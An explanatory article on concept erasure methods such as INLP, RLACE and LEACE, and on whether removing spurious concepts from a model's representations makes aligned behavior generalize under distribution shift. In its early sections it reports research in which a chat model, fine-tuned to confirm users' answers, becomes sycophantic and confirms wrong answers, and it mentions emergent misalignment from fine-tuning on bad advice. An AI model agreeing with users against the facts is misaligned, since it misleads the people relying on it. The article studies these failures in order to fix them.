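# Does removing spurious concepts from a model's representations make aligned behavior generalize?

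## What does it mean to remove a spurious concept from a model?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that edit a neural network's internal state to remove a chosen piece of information, such as an applicant's gender or a user's opinion. It is one proposed remedy for a common failure of machine learning. A network learns whatever patterns help it match the right answers in its training examples, including spurious concepts, which are features that merely accompany the right answer. The feature it ought to use is called the main-task feature. As long as the two occur together, nobody can tell from the model's answers which one it relies on. When they stop occurring together, a model that relied on the spurious concept fails. The hope is that a model without access to the spurious concept will have to use the main-task feature, and will then behave well in conditions that its training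 never covered.

### Two models that learn the wrong thing

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a classifier that tells cows from penguins. Cows usually stand on grass and penguins on snow. Suppose the training set holds 500 photographs of each animal, and 475 of each show the usual background. The rule "grass means cow, snow means penguin" then labels 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly without using any features of the animals.

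Plain training, which papers call empirical risk minimization or ERM, has no objection to this rule beyond the 50 mistakes. It adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average error on the pooled training data as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is a photograph, y its correct label, f the network and ℓ a penalty for wrong answers. The formula has no term for the background. A rule based on the animal's shape would do better, getting 1,000 out of 1,000 right, but grass is green and easy to detect. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that plain training favors the spurious feature when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn.

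The average also hides errors concentrated in one subgroup. The grass rule scores 95% overall but 0% on the 25 penguins standing on grass. For this reason, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

The grass rule's accuracy falls to 50% if half of the animals in new photographs stand on the unusual background, and to 5% if the correlation reverses. Such a difference between the training data and later data is a distribution shift. Some researchers reverse the correlation on purpose. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In their training data, every review that mentions ambiance has a score of 3 or 4, and every other review has a score of 2 or less. Their test data have the opposite correlation.

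The second example concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. A developer rewards a chat model for correct answers to questions on which the user has already given an opinion. The users are right 90% of the time, so a model that always agrees with them gets 90% of the reward. Researchers call the resulting habit of agreeing with users sycophancy.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built a real and purer version of this in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small chat model on problems about the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. In some conversations the user simply asks for the solution. In the rest the user proposes an answer and asks the model to confirm it. The proposed answer is always correct, so the data contain no sycophancy. After training, the model was more likely to confirm wrong answers, including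 answers about capital cities and medicine, on questions that it answered correctly when asked directly. The training did not favor confirming only correct answers over confirming every answer, because both fit the data equally well.

### Representations, directions and probes

To remove a concept from a model, one first has to find it in the model's representations. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. That list is the layer's representation of the input. A language model produces one list per token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. In Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, each list has 5,120 numbers.

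Single numbers in the list rarely stand for anything a person would recognize. Concepts more often correspond to directions, that is, to fixed combinations of many numbers. Moving a representation one way along the direction makes it more like that of a grass photograph, and moving it the other way makes it more like that of a snow photograph. A common way to find such a direction is to average the representations of many grass photographs, average those of many snow photographs, and subtract. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then the product v·z measures how much of the concept the representation z contains. Removing the direction, or ablating it, means subtracting exactly that much:

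$$\tilde{z} = z - (v \cdot z)\,v$$

A toy model might represent an animal and its background with two numbers. The first is +1 for a cow and −1 for a penguin, and the second is +1 for grass and −1 for snow. A penguin on grass is then (−1, +1), and a penguin on snow is (−1, −1). Ablating the background direction turns both into (−1, 0), which still encodes the animal but not the background.

In real networks, a concept need not correspond to a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes this correspondence as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

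Researchers usually check whether a representation contains a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the representation alone. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of the representation's numbers, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can detect more complicated encodings. If a probe succeeds, the information is there in some form, but the probe may be using a correlated concept. For example, a probe trained to detect grass may partly rely on horns. If a probe fails, either the information is absent or the probe is too weak to detect it.

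### Three claims that are easy to run together

"We removed the concept" can mean at least three things.

- **Unreadable:** a probe of some stated kind can no longer read the concept from the representation.
- **Unused:** the model's output no longer depends on the concept. Change the background and hold everything else fixed, and the answer stays the same.
- **Robust:** the model's behavior stays good when the correlation between the concept and the right answer changes.

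A user of the model cares only about robustness. Most erasure methods aim directly at unreadability because it is easy to define and check, but neither unreadability nor non-use ensures robustness.

If we replace every representation with zeros, for example, no probe can read the background from them, and the classifier's output cannot depend on it. But the classifier is now useless, because it gives every photograph the same label and gets half of them wrong.

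Removing one spurious feature can lead a model to rely on another, which is known as bias substitution. Suppose that most of the penguin photographs came from one agency, which stamps its logo in the corner. Someone erases the background perfectly and trains a new classifier on what is left. The logo is now the easiest cue, so the classifier learns to rely on it and fails much as before on photographs without the logo.

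Even when a linear probe cannot read a concept from a layer, later layers may still be able to use it. Suppose a layer encodes a snow background as 0 and a grass background as +1 or −1, half the time each. The average is 0 for both backgrounds, so a linear probe fitted by logistic regression learns only a constant guess, but a later layer can recover the background exactly by taking the absolute value. In a chat model, even if someone erases the user's opinion from the last token's representation, later layers can retrieve it again from the positions of the user's words earlier in the conversation.

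A model's output can also be independent of a concept that is still in its representation. In the toy representation with one number for the animal and one for the background, if the final layer gives the animal a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0, a probe can read the background perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on it. The model then classifies every penguin on a lawn correctly. Something like this is possible in practice. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained on spuriously correlated data tend to learn both the intended and the spurious features, and that retraining only the final layer, which leaves the representation unchanged, can reduce reliance on the spurious ones.

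A model can sometimes use the spurious concept and still be robust. If it gives the animal a weight of 3 and the background a weight of 1, a clear penguin on grass scores −3 + 1 = −2. The background changes the score, but the model still classifies the image as a penguin. A blurry penguin on grass, whose animal value is only −0.2 instead of −1, scores −0.6 + 1 = +0.4 and is misclassified as a cow. The harder the new cases are to classify, the less the model can rely on the background and remain robust.

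For the chat model, making the user's claim unreadable from the representations may be the wrong goal. A model that could not represent the claim could not be sycophantic about it, but it could not correct it either. To tell a user that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6 and not 8, the model has to represent that the user said 8. The goal should be to remove the influence of that fact on the model's verdict.

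Erasure can still be useful. Making a concept unreadable makes the model robust if three further premises hold, so how often erasure works depends on how often they do. First, the concept must be unreadable to everything downstream in the model, not just to the probe that was trained. Second, the representation must contain the main-task feature and keep it after the removal. Third, there must be no other spurious cue that the model could use instead.

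In experiments that try to explain a model, there is a similar difference between whether information can be read from the model and whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that information is present, but a model may carry information that no later step uses. The standard test for use is to remove the information and see whether the output changes. A large change is evidence that the model was using the information, provided that the removal didn't damage something else. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the information was unused than it looks, because the model may have relied on a second copy.

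### Spurious for what purpose?

In statistics a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 of the papers, was that it does not generalize to new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task, unlike what a human would use, or harmful. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer wants the model to do and is rarely a property of the data.

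This seems right, and it matters for erasure. Gender is a standard example of a concept that a hiring model should ignore. Bell and Wang cite Amazon's screening tool, which marked down women's résumés after training on résumés that came mostly from men. In medicine, though, gender can be the main-task feature. The FDA, the US drug regulator, explains in its *Questions and Answers* on the sleeping pill zolpidem that it cut the recommended dose of the immediate-release form for women from 10 mg to 5 mg, because women clear the drug more slowly and may still be impaired the next morning. For men, it asks only that doctors consider the lower dose. Removing the representation of gender from a chat model would make it fairer when it screens résumés but worse when it answers questions about doses.

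Gender is also relevant in some areas of law. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US conscription, which applies to men and not to women. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that the paper reviews, 32 rest on treating all groups alike, so a model blind to group differences could pass them. Likewise, the user's opinion is irrelevant to computing a greatest common divisor but very relevant to recommending a restaurant.

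Robustness is also relative to the distributions considered, because any correlation fails in some distribution and so no model can generalize to all of them. Anyone who claims that erasure makes behavior generalize therefore has to specify the change in conditions they mean.

### When the removal happens

Researchers can remove a concept from a model at three stages, and the choice of stage mainly affects which parts of the model can still adapt.

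Erasure after training leaves the network's parameters fixed. Holstege and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to compute the representations, erase the background from them, and train a new linear classifier to recognize the animal from what remains. This classifier will use any trace of the background that the erasure missed if that trace helps on the training data.

Erasure at run time uses added code to edit a finished model's representations while it processes its input, without any further training. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edit representations of race and gender this way while a language model screens job applicants. They contrast this with instructing the model to disregard race and gender, which leaves that information in its representations.

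Run-time edits include steering, ablation and affine editing. Suppose men's résumés average 4 along a gender direction and women's average 2. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so subtracting 1 gives averages of 3 and 1 and leaves the gap unchanged. Ablation sets every résumé to 0, which closes the gap but gives the later layers a value that may never have occurred in training. Affine editing sets every résumé to a chosen neutral value, here the midpoint, 3. Since nothing is retrained, the later layers can't adjust to the edit. They also can't learn a way around it, which *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) identifies as a difference between editing a frozen model and letting training continue after the edit.

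Erasure during training is the most ambitious of the three because it aims to influence what the model learns. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tunes a language model on bad advice while projecting a small set of directions out of its representations at every step, so that training cannot build on those directions. But every trainable part of the model can adapt, so the model may still learn the same behavior in another way.

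Invariance learning has the same goal and also acts during training, but it doesn't need a probe or a direction. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as photographs from different countries, so that the spurious correlation is stronger in some than in others. The developer then trains the model to use only features that have the same relation to the answer in every environment.

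### What would count as a yes

The question is whether removing a spurious concept from a model's representations makes good behavior persist when the correlation that produced the problem changes. To answer it, researchers need to test the model's behavior under a shift that they can specify and did not use to fit the erasure. A probe's accuracy dropping to chance is not enough to answer the question.

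A test of removal also has to cover all the behavior that matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which reuses part of the greatest-common-divisor data, tests a model on questions where the user offers no answer, a correct answer or a wrong one. All three are needed because a model that always contradicts the user would score perfectly when the user is wrong, and a model that can no longer do arithmetic might seem uninfluenced by the user.

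Erasure should work better than plain training on the same data. It should also work better than removing a random direction of the same size, since any disturbance to a model may change its behavior a little. Ideally, it should also beat easier fixes, such as adding conversations in which the user is wrong. Erasure might work for only one kind of concept, or at only one of the three times, but even that partial success would be useful.

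## How is a concept erased from a representation, and what is guaranteed afterwards?

Erasure methods differ mainly in which probes they can stop from predicting the concept. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call representations guarded against a class of probes if no probe in that class can predict the concept better than always guessing its most common value would. A good eraser guards the representations while changing them as little as possible.

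### Training against an adversary

The earliest neural methods removed the concept during training. An encoder h turns a text x into a representation, a classifier f predicts the task label y from it, and an adversary a, which is itself a small probe, tries to predict the concept c. The adversary learns to reduce its own error, while the encoder and classifier learn to minimize

$$\ell\big(f(h(x)),\,y\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\ell\big(a(h(x)),\,c\big)$$

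Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary's error rises, and λ sets the weight of this term. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the concept seems to be gone from the representation.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training had erased the concept. They trained a network to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji, alongside an adversary trained to predict the author's race, using dialect as a proxy. The adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance on their balanced data. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture on the same tweets. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0% and the fresh probe 56.0%. On 166,000 new tweets, the fresh probe scored 59.7%. A probe scored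 64.5% without any adversary, so the training had removed some of the information about race, but far from all.

A natural explanation is that the encoder can lower its loss as much by re-encoding the concept in a form the current adversary cannot yet detect as by removing it. An adversary at chance then shows only that one probe, with its current weights, fails. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out one alternative, that the encoder had removed the concept only from its training tweets, because fresh probes recovered it from those tweets too. They also found that the tweets from which probes recovered the concept most consistently contained rarer words, perhaps because the encoder had too few chances to adjust to them. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and ensembles of adversaries helped in some cases, but with ten adversaries the network could no longer learn the main task.

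Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) later found a more extreme case in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict people's professions from short biographies, alongside an adversary trained to predict each person's gender from BERT's representations. The adversary's accuracy ended near chance, but new probes recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. Since then, researchers have usually judged an eraser by probes trained after the erasure.

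### Projecting out directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues gave up on the contest and edited the finished representations instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, has three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe, with weights w, that predicts the concept from the representation z.
2. Remove the direction w from every representation, which makes that probe useless:

$$z \;\leftarrow\; z - \frac{w\cdot z}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

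3. Fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until no new probe beats guessing.

They tried it on word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that each represent a single word. The words they chose lean male or female in how people use them. At first, a linear probe could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%.

INLP can take many rounds because removing the best linear probe's direction can leave other directions that still predict the concept. Let g be +1 for a man's biography and −1 for a woman's, let s be +1 for a long biography and −1 for a short one, and suppose all four combinations are equally common. If the representation is (g + s, s), the best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first and gets g exactly, so INLP removes the direction (1, −1). This leaves the average of the two numbers, g/2 + s, which is still higher for men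 than for women on average. A probe with a well-placed threshold can use it to classify three of the four combinations correctly. The second round removes this average too, which erases the rest of the representation, including the information about length.

INLP went wrong in the first step because it removed the direction that best predicts gender, which isn't the direction whose removal hurts prediction most. In the example, men's representations average (1, 0) and women's average (−1, 0), so the two groups differ on average only in the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, s), which keeps all the information about length and none about gender.

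Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, or RLACE, searches for the most harmful removal directly. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues set it up as a game between a linear probe θ and a projection P that may remove only k directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(c_n,\;\theta\cdot P z_n\big)$$

If the probe is a linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction of covariance between the representation and the concept. They found no such formula for classification, so they also allow blends of projections, which makes the search over P tractable. They then alternate between small improvements to the probe and to P.

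Removing one direction from BERT's representations of biographies was enough to lower a linear probe's accuracy for gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% that comes from always guessing the more common gender. INLP needed about 100 directions for the same effect. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a simpler method also needs only one direction. A single projection along the difference between two groups' averages removed the concept from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

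### LEACE: an exact condition for linear probes

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why averages matter so much. They proved that the following statements are equivalent, where c is the concept label, coded as a 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the others:

- every value of the concept has the same average representation, so E[z | c = i] = E[z] for every i;
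- every number in the representation has zero covariance with the concept label;
- no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

If every group has the same average representation, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex loss (one that curves upward, like squared error or the usual logistic loss). A linear probe's output for a group's average representation is the average of its outputs for that group, and with a convex loss, spreading predictions around their average can't reduce the expected loss. So the probe does at least as badly as it would if each representation were replaced by its group's average. When those averages are all equal, the replacement would make the probe give everyone the same answer. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal under the logistic loss, no small change to the probe's weights can reduce the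 loss, and this condition implies that the group averages are equal.

The theorem limits a linear probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is −1 two thirds of the time and +2 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns only a constant. But if the groups are equally large, a hand-set threshold at −0.5 classifies 83% of cases correctly. The claim that no linear probe can beat guessing is therefore slightly overstated, though it fairly describes probes trained in the usual way.

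Many edits satisfy the condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the representations least on average:

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(z - \mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

From right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall average. The matrix W then whitens the data, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result, which is the part of the representation that carries the linear information about the concept. Everything in the formula comes from averages and covariances, so LEACE needs no training loop.

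In the biography example, LEACE turns (g + s, s) into (s, s). It uses the second number to calculate how much of the first is due to gender, and subtracts only that. Projecting out the first number gives (0, s), which is just as well guarded, but the mean squared distance from the original representations is twice as large.

On BERT representations of biographies, LEACE reduced a linear probe for gender to chance accuracy and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE. Its effect on bias is harder to interpret. Belrose and colleagues measured the difference in how often a profession classifier recognizes men and women in each profession, such as male and female surgeons, and combined these gaps over all professions. The combined gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure. It rose again to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, even though gender was still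 not linearly readable by the theorem's standard. Part of the initial drop had therefore occurred because the classifier had not yet adapted to the edit.

### Erasing what nonlinear probes can read

A small neural network can still recover a concept when the class averages are equal. One recovered gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and above 90% after RLACE. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that plain LEACE reliably made the erased features harder for networks to learn. Its quadratic erasure methods, which extend LEACE from averages to variances and covariances, all backfired, and the paper advises caution in using them.

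One response is to match everything at once. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, present LEOPARD, which learns a projection onto r dimensions such that the whole distribution of men's representations coincides with that of women's. It measures the difference between the two distributions by maximum mean discrepancy. With k(z, z′) as a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 with distance, this is

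$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(m,m') + \mathbb{E}\,k(w,w') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(m,w)$$

where m and m′ are two random men's representations and w and w′ two random women's. If men's representations resemble each other more than they resemble women's, the quantity is positive. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD works better after LEACE has removed the differences in averages, so Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend running the two in sequence.

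Removing whole dimensions to erase a concept with a complicated encoding also removes a lot of other information. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions. With 150 of them left, a nonlinear probe predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, close to the 53.5% from guessing, but accuracy for profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, both accuracies were 54.1%.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to avoid this by controlling where the edited representations end up. Their premise is that representations of real inputs occupy a thin, curved region of the space, a manifold, and that edits which leave this region damage other concepts. MANCE repeats these steps:

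1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and compute for each representation the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the representation's nearest neighbors among unedited representations, and work out the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those directions.
4. Reduce the representation's component along the result, moving it by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbors.

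Every eighth round a fresh probe replaces the old one, so that information the old probe missed can come to light.

The method was tested in 119 settings. Of these, 39 combine 13 language models with three concepts (gender, safety and sycophancy), and the other 80 concern attributes of faces in photographs. Each setting has control concepts, such as profession when the target is gender, and the comparison limits how much a method may reduce accuracy on them. In the language-model settings, with a limit of one percentage point, a nonlinear probe still beat guessing by an average of 18.3 points after LEACE, 14.1 after INLP and 1.6 after MANCE++, the strongest version of the method, which first runs LEACE and a covariance correction. With a limit of three points, the probe did no better than guessing on average after MANCE++, and it fell to chance in 32 of the 37 settings where MANCE++ stayed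 within the limit. After an otherwise similar method without the manifold constraint, the probe beat guessing by 6 to 10 points, which supports the premise behind the constraint.

These numbers probably overstate the erasure a little. Avitan and colleagues evaluate every step of an iterative method on the test data and report the step with the least leakage, so some of the near-perfect scores will be due to luck. Their probe is also a small network with 128 hidden units, and a larger one might detect more leakage. Gender, which is closely tied to profession, was much harder to erase than the other concepts. Under the one-point limit, MANCE++ brought gender prediction down to chance in only 3 of the 13 models. Linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy.

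None of this comes with a theorem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, a paper from October 2026, supply one under strong assumptions. They train an encoder e that compresses the representation z, and a decoder d that has to rebuild z from e(z) together with the true concept label c:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|z - d(e(z),\,c)\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\text{HSIC}\big(e(z),\,c\big)$$

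HSIC measures statistical dependence and, with a suitable similarity function, is zero only when two variables are independent. Because the decoder is given the concept directly, the encoder doesn't have to store it, but it must store everything else or the reconstruction fails. If reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is exactly zero, then no probe of any kind can recover the concept from e(z), and no other concept-free code could retain more of the original.

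Training on finite data meets neither condition exactly. More importantly, the theorem assumes that everything else in the representation is statistically independent of the concept. A spurious correlation violates this assumption because the main-task feature then depends on the concept. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible in that case. In their simulations, small violations did only a little harm.

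In practice, after the method was applied to BERT's representations, gender could be predicted from them with about 56% accuracy, and profession still with about 74%. The strongest earlier method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to reduce dependence on the concept (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*). At the same gender accuracy, its profession accuracy was only about 61%, even though it used profession labels.

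The table below shows results for erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies. The INLP and RLACE figures come from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, and the Obliviator and autoencoder figures come from Simai and colleagues. The data and classifiers vary somewhat between papers, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Eraser | Probe | Gender accuracy afterwards (guessing: about 53.5%) | Profession accuracy |
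|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 100 directions | linear | 53.2% | 79.1% → 71.9% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | linear | 52.5% | 79.1% → 78.9% |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | linear | chance | 79.3% → 78.1% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD (150 dimensions) | nonlinear | 55.9% | 80.0% → 65.5% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | nonlinear | about 56% | about 61% afterwards |
| Conditional autoencoder | nonlinear | about 56% | about 74% afterwards |

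Linear erasure removes almost no other useful information here. Nonlinear erasure removes more, although that loss has shrunk quickly. Some loss is unavoidable when the erased concept correlates with the wanted one.

### Simpler edits inside language models

Another drawback of using Obliviator or the autoencoder's encoder inside a language model is that their output may not have the format the next layer requires. Researchers who edit a running model mostly use much simpler operations, and LEACE's theorem helps determine which of these guarantee anything.

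Let v be the difference between two groups' average representations, scaled to length 1. The two averages differ only along v, so ablating v makes them equal. By the theorem, the representations then no longer help a linear probe predict the group. This holds only if v comes from the averages. If v is instead the weight vector of a trained probe, ablating it is a single round of INLP and may leave plenty of information about the group that linear probes can still use.

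Affine editing ablates the direction and then adds back a constant:

$$\tilde z = z - (v\cdot z)\,v + m\,v, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v\cdot\mu_1 + v\cdot\mu_2\big)$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two group averages, so m is the midpoint between them along v. The constant carries no information because it is the same for everyone, so the guarantee is the same as for ablation. The constant only keeps the edited values within the range that the later layers received in training. Karvonen and Marks use this kind of edit in their hiring experiments.

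Steering leaves the gap between the groups unchanged, so a classifier can still tell them apart, but it can change behavior. Simai and colleagues compared several edits of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. They also measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less likely under the original model. Adding a fixed vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.076 and raised perplexity from 3.44 to 4.03. Doubling the vector lowered toxicity to 0.029 but raised perplexity to 6.60. Their autoencoder, which converts toxic representations into nontoxic ones, is much more elaborate, but at its mildest setting it did only slightly better than the original vector, with a toxicity score of 0.074 and a perplexity of 3.81.

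Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a different way to choose what to remove. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary of directions:

$$z \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and most of the activations aᵢ are zero for any given input. Researchers look for a feature j that is active mainly when the concept is present, and switch it off by subtracting aⱼdⱼ from the representation. Unlike ablation, this doesn't change the representations of inputs on which the feature is inactive. But the procedure doesn't ensure that the group averages become equal. The concept may be spread over several features, or sit partly in the remainder that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so switching off one feature doesn't guarantee that the concept is hidden even from linear probes.

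### What the guarantees leave out

A small example shows how little zero covariance can mean. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for profession (+1 for a surgeon, −1 for a nurse) and one for gender (+1 for a man, −1 for a woman). There are as many surgeons as nurses, 90% of the surgeons are men, and 90% of the nurses are women. LEACE sets the gender number to 0, as one would hope. But because the profession number covaries with gender, LEACE also subtracts 0.8 times gender from it:

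| | Profession number before | Profession number after |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 0.2 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 1.8 |
| Male nurse | −1 | −1.8 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −0.2 |

After the erasure, men and women both average 0, as the theorem guarantees. But the four kinds of people all have different values, so a nonlinear probe can identify everyone's gender perfectly. Among surgeons alone, even a linear probe can do so, although no probe could have identified a surgeon's gender from this number before the erasure.

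Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had already warned that erasure can stop probes from predicting a concept across a whole dataset but not within its subgroups. They addressed this by fitting each round's probe within a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) measured the problem for LEACE. Within groups that shared a task label, probes still scored up to 0.671 after the erasure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. When the concept and the task were strongly associated, LEACE made the concept easier to predict within groups. A variant, TC-LEACE, brought linear probes close to 0.5 within groups for one chest X-ray encoder, but nonlinear probes could still recover the concept after either method.

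How much nonlinear leakage matters depends on what comes after the edit. If only a linear classifier follows, it can't use most of what a nonlinear probe finds, and the INLP and RLACE papers both recommend their methods only for this case. In the middle of a language model, many nonlinear layers follow. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can, in general, prevent all of these layers from recovering the concept without destroying the representation. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept like an encrypted message, and removing it may be as hard as breaking the encryption.

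The theorem also covers only one layer's representations, so later layers can still rebuild the concept from the context. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the erasers from the first layer to the last because each edit changes what the next layer receives. As a test, they removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions at every layer made no difference. So the model was relying on this information, and scrubbing blocked much of that use. They leave open whether a network trained further under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

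Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, also found that removing a concept from one layer can be insufficient. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit, and tested them on digits without stripes. During training they repeatedly fitted a linear probe for stripes and penalized the size of the probe's weights, to make stripes hard to detect from the network's representations. For one network, applying the penalty just before the output gave 84% accuracy on digits without stripes. Applying it to the widest middle layer as well raised this to about 98%.

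The remaining gap, and the most important one for generalization, is that every guarantee here holds only for the distribution the eraser was fitted on. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues state as a limitation that INLP assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. In the example of surgeons and nurses, suppose a hospital applies the fitted eraser to a staff in which half of each profession are men. Men's edited values now average −0.8 and women's +0.8, and a linear probe can identify gender correctly 75% of the time. This happens because the eraser still subtracts 0.8, which was right only for the old correlation.

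Direct tests of this case are hard to find, especially for a fixed eraser such as LEACE fitted on one dataset and applied to another. The closest is a second experiment by Klochkov and colleagues. They fitted the stripe probe on letters instead of digits, so the network never saw a digit without stripes during training. Accuracy on plain digits was only about 3 points lower than when they fitted the probe on digits. This is encouraging, but stripes look the same behind a letter as behind a digit, and the network could adapt to the penalty throughout its training. A gender direction fitted on biographies and applied to a finished chat model's medical conversations would have neither advantage.

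## Why does erasing an unwanted concept also damage the wanted one?

In the surgeons and nurses example, LEACE changed the profession number because it covaried with gender. Methods that find a concept by training a probe have the same problem, because the probe uses any feature that helps predict the concept. The problem always arises with spurious concepts because they are, by definition, correlated with the right answer. Avitan and colleagues say erasure is difficult because it risks damaging correlated concepts.

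### A worked example

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, a spurious feature s and a main-task feature m. Each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The task label is the sign of m, and the concept to erase is the sign of s.

For Gaussian features, covariance with the sign of s is proportional to covariance with s itself, which is 1 for s and 0.8 for m. The best linear predictor of the concept is s alone, because m adds no information about it once s is known. The formula from *LEACE* therefore subtracts s from the first number and 0.8s from the second:

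$$(s,\;m)\;\mapsto\;(s,\;m)-s\,(1,\;0.8)\;=\;(0,\;\;m-0.8s)$$

The feature that remains, m − 0.8s, has zero covariance with s. For jointly Gaussian features, this means the two are independent, so not even a nonlinear probe can recover the concept, and the erasure is perfect by the usual standard.

A new classifier can now use only the sign of m − 0.8s, and its accuracy depends on how often that sign matches the sign of m. Let r be the correlation between the two features. Rescaled to variance 1, the remaining feature equals rm + √(1 − r²)w, where w is Gaussian noise independent of m. Plotted on a plane, the points (m, w) scatter equally in all directions. The line where m is zero and the line where the remaining feature is zero cross at an angle of arccos(r), and the two signs disagree only in the two opposite wedges between the lines. These wedges cover a share arccos(r)/π of the plane,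 so

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

If s and m have correlation ρ in the data where someone uses the classifier, then m − 0.8s has covariance 1 − 0.8ρ with m and variance 1.64 − 1.6ρ, which gives

$$r=\frac{1-0.8\rho}{\sqrt{1.64-1.6\rho}}$$

| Correlation of s and m | r | Accuracy after LEACE | Accuracy using s alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.600 | 70.5% | 79.5% |
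| 0 | 0.781 | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| −0.8 | 0.960 | 90.9% | 20.5% |

Given enough data, plain training on the unedited representation would produce a classifier that uses m alone and scores 100% in every row. So erasure does harm in all three conditions.

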